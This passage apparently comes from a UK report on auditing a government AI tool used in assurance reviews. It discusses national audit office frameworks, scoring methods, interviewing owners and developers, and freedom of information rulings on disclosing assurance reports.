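For more detail, a committee could turn to the AI auditing catalogue that the National Audit Office produced with its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. The catalogue covers governance and accountability, data, model development, evaluation before launch, change control and monitoring in live use. A helper tool lists the controls that auditors should expect and makes the evidence easier to collect. Our table covers most of these areas but has little on data or on how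 the supplier built its model. An auditor would need other documents for those, which the supplier might not provide.

Riksrevisjonen's questions, which draw on an earlier edition of the catalogue, give a good idea of the evidence auditors want. One is whether the organisation has defined roles, responsibilities and powers, including ownership, and whether people have applied them. Morgan's table would answer the first part, but only the completed records could answer the second. Other questions cover how the organisation monitors its logs, how it authorises changes and whether it recorded the reasons for its design choices.

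Riksrevisjonen rates each answer low, medium or high (0, 0.5 or 1) and turns the scores in each category into a percentage. Some systems need only a low or medium rating on a given point, and that would suit the office move. But an average can hide a serious gap. The framework has twelve questions on governance and accountability, so a system rated high on eleven and low on ownership would still score 92 per cent. A committee should therefore look at the ownership rating separately.

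Committee members don't need to be data scientists. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, the Norwegian office's chief data scientist, compares auditing the development of an AI system to auditing any other project. A simple question, such as who will maintain the model once the consultants have left, can reveal a lot. The National Audit Office warns in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that a model's developers are almost never its owners and that owners may not tell developers what they need, so there is good reason to interview the two groups separately.

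An internal auditor could do a basic check of our review in an afternoon. They would ask the tool owner, assurance lead, team leader and sponsor separately which decisions were theirs. If two people claim the same decision, or nobody claims the version check, the table has failed, whatever its wording. The auditor would then trace one recommendation back to its source page and open the page behind one dropped finding. They would also check the date of the reading list, because a list written after the team saw the findings may have been made to fit them.

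The auditor should also ask when each person last refused something. A tool owner who has never turned down a use, or an assurance lead who has never left the tool out of a review, may have received only good proposals, or may be approving whatever they are sent without scrutiny.

The National Audit Office could examine all this, but NISTA shouldn't count on it happening soon. The National Audit Office expects to have only a few case studies of auditing government AI in 2026–27, and doesn't expect such audits to become routine until 2030 or later. Its own arrangements for AI are still fairly general, though it plans to publish more specific documents on risk and decisions this financial year. Its AI strategy gives overall accountability to the Executive Team, a group rather than one person, and describes AI as augmenting professional expertise without replacing it, much as NISTA described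 Scout.

### What the public can see

Anyone can request an assurance report under freedom of information law, but the government may refuse. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rules on disputes, and has ruled both for and against disclosing assurance reviews.

In 2009 somebody asked for the titles, colour ratings and recommendations from a year of gateway reviews (now called gate reviews) in several departments. The Office of Government Commerce, which ran the reviews, released nearly all the titles but withheld the rest. According to a summary of *Office of Government Commerce (Decision Notice)*, the Commissioner accepted that exemptions for audit work and policymaking applied, but decided that the public interest favoured disclosure. The office had 35 days to release what it had withheld under those exemptions.

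By contrast, the ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2023) decision let the Cabinet Office withhold reviews of the government's New Hospital Programme under the audit exemption, which protects work that disclosure would be likely to harm. Ratings and recommendations may be easier to obtain than whole reviews, but two cases are too few to establish that. Someone asking for Morgan's report couldn't be confident of getting it.

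Even a successful request would reveal little about who made each decision. NISTA blacks out reviewers' names, and if it did the same in the decision register, a reader could learn that the team leader dropped a finding, but not that the same person had dropped similar findings in five other reviews. NISTA could make such patterns visible by replacing each person's name with the same code in every review. Anyone who knew who had led one review could then identify that person in the others, so it would be safer to give the codes to an audit committee than to publish them.

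The government publishes sponsors' appointment letters, so the sponsor may be the only person the public can name after the failed migration. NISTA could partly correct that imbalance without identifying any reviewer, by publishing the tool owner's job title, the tool's permitted uses and known errors, and the dates of any suspension.
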